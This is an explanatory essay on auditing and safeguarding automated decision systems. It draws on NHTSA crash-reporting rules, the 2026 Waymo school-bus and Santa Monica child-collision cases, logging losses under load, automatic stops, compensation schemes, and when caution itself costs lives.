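Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that its staff often took several days to follow up anyway, and that companies usually phoned or wrote at once about notable crashes. NHTSA kept the five-day limit because evidence might disappear if companies took longer.

NHTSA publishes most of each report. But a company can ask it to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. Without the software version, an outside auditor can't easily tell whether several crashes share one fault.

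### Waymo's collision and school bus incidents

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The five-day rule covers such a crash, and Waymo says it contacted NHTSA the same day, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations, and the NTSB released preliminary findings within seven weeks. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB used video from the taxi's own cameras and a school security camera.

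The NTSB was also investigating a Waymo taxi that had illegally passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. The taxi had stopped correctly and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past. Video of the street alone would have made this look like a software error, but the recorded exchange showed that the worker had made the mistake.

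NHTSA's order would not have required a report on the Austin incident, because there was no crash. Cameras on the buses provided the evidence of many similar incidents. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Austin's school district had documented 23 of them by late January. The incidents continued after Waymo updated its software and issued a recall.

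In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo had told the regulator that it finished its software update on 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after that date. The public filing does not give the total, and judging whether the taxis had improved would require knowing how many school buses they met before and after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

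### How speed damages the evidence

A fast system can fail to record the moments that investigators need. In *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, Temel (2026) simulated a warehouse robot that made ten decisions a second and logged its reasons for each. The system lost the record in 5 of 500 decision cycles because it was under heavy load and took too long to write the log.

Temel built failures into the simulation, so the 1 per cent figure does not estimate how often real robots lose records. The paper's breakdown by scenario also implies one lost record, not five, and places it in the scenario where a forklift was on a collision course with the robot.

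Losing even a small share of the log can distort an audit, because records aren't lost at random. Suppose a bank's system makes a million decisions, 10,000 of them during an overload, and the log loses half of those 10,000. The log is still 99.5 per cent complete, but if the overload caused the errors, half of the evidence about them is gone, and a random sample of the surviving records will underestimate the error rate.

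Unsynchronised clocks can also make events appear in the wrong order. If two servers' clocks differ by 50 milliseconds, a system that makes 2,000 decisions a second makes 100 decisions in that gap. An investigator may not be able to tell whether a fraud warning arrived before or after the bank approved a payment. In the Tempe crash, about 0.2 seconds separated the software's slowdown plan from the safety driver's action, so a small delay in the data could hide which came first. Operators can number each system's events in sequence and record how far its clock may differ from the others.

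Logging can also slow the system. If software handles decisions one at a time and waits two milliseconds for each record to reach the disk, it can make at most 500 decisions a second. It could hold the records in memory and write them later, but then a power failure would destroy the most recent ones. In Temel's simulation, producing the explanations took only about 0.12 milliseconds per decision, though Temel warns that real robots may take longer.

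Storage is also a problem. Temel estimates that 100,000 robots would produce more than 30 petabytes of uncompressed records in six months. The proposed solution is to keep full details for 24 hours, then reduce the records of unflagged decisions to summaries. If a robot damages a gas pipe and the leak appears a week later, investigators may find only the summary.

An operator can decide in advance that the system must not act if it can't keep a record. A payment system can refuse new payments while its log catches up, though this delays customers. A self-driving car on a motorway can't stop making decisions, so it needs enough spare recording capacity to last until it reaches a safe place.

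### What to settle before deployment

Operators and regulators can restrict what a system may do so that even its worst mistake does limited harm. A trading firm can cap the money at risk, and a bank can cap the number of payments it blocks per minute. After the Tempe crash, Uber reduced its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which cuts a car's kinetic energy by more than two-thirds. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted the robotaxi company Zoox from some vehicle standards on condition that the agency could set operating limits and relax them as the technology improved, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

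Automatic stops reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose the payment system normally gets 0.1 per cent of its decisions wrong, or about 10 in five seconds, and a fault raises this to 0.5 per cent, or about 50. The bank could halt the system whenever it makes 30 or more errors in a five-second period. If errors occur independently, this rule would detect the fault in 99.9 per cent of periods throughout which it is present, so the system would usually stop within ten seconds of the fault starting. The rule would also cause a false alarm about once every eight months.

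The stop works only if another program can recognise errors immediately. Knight could have compared the orders entering its software with those leaving it. A bank that learns of fraud through disputes weeks later has no such immediate signal. The operator also has to decide who may restart the system and what they must check first. Otherwise, staff under pressure may switch it back on without checking.

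Compensation can also be agreed before anyone gets hurt. The operator would pay a set amount for a specified kind of harm, and the injured person would not have to prove fault. A child hit by a robotaxi may have medical bills even if the car braked better than a human could have, and her family can't be expected to prove a software defect from records that the company holds. If an operator's cars injured ten people per million trips and it paid each an average of £20,000, the scheme would cost 20p a trip. Payments would also give the operator a reason to prevent injuries, though they could not make up for a death. People with unusually large losses would still need a way to claim more.

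The last option is not to automate the decision. This makes most sense when a mistake would be grave and permanent, and no limit or automatic stop would reliably contain it. The refusal can be partial, as when school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school, which would have let its taxis run at other times. Handing the decision to a human does not rule out mistakes, as the remote worker's mistake in Austin shows.

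### When caution costs lives

All these safeguards can do harm if the fast system is better than the people it replaces. Blad quotes Waymo's claim that its taxi hit the child in Santa Monica at under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. At 6 mph a car has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14. In the Austin incident, five other vehicles passed the same stopped school bus. Keeping automated cars off the road could therefore expose people to more dangerous drivers, and an automatic trading halt can cost customers money if it is a false alarm.

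Waymo's comparison comes from its own model and assumes the human was also driving at 17 mph. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past double-parked cars outside a school. NHTSA is examining how the taxi was meant to behave there, which may matter more than how quickly it braked.

Automated cars that are usually safer than human drivers can still carry a risk that individual drivers don't, because a bad software update can affect a whole fleet rather than one car. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year on certain routes and automated cars would kill 60, but each year there is also a one-in-ten chance of a fleet-wide fault that kills 500 more people before the cars stop. The expected number of deaths with automated cars is then 60 + 0.1 × 500 = 110 a year, so people are safer with human drivers.

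If automatic stops reduce the deaths from such a fault to 100, the expected total falls to 70. Even if false alarms send some passengers back to human drivers and cause five more deaths a year, the total is 75. In this example, automation is worth having only with the stops. When nobody can estimate the chance of such a fault, the operator can start with a small fleet and monitor each update on a few cars before installing it on the rest.
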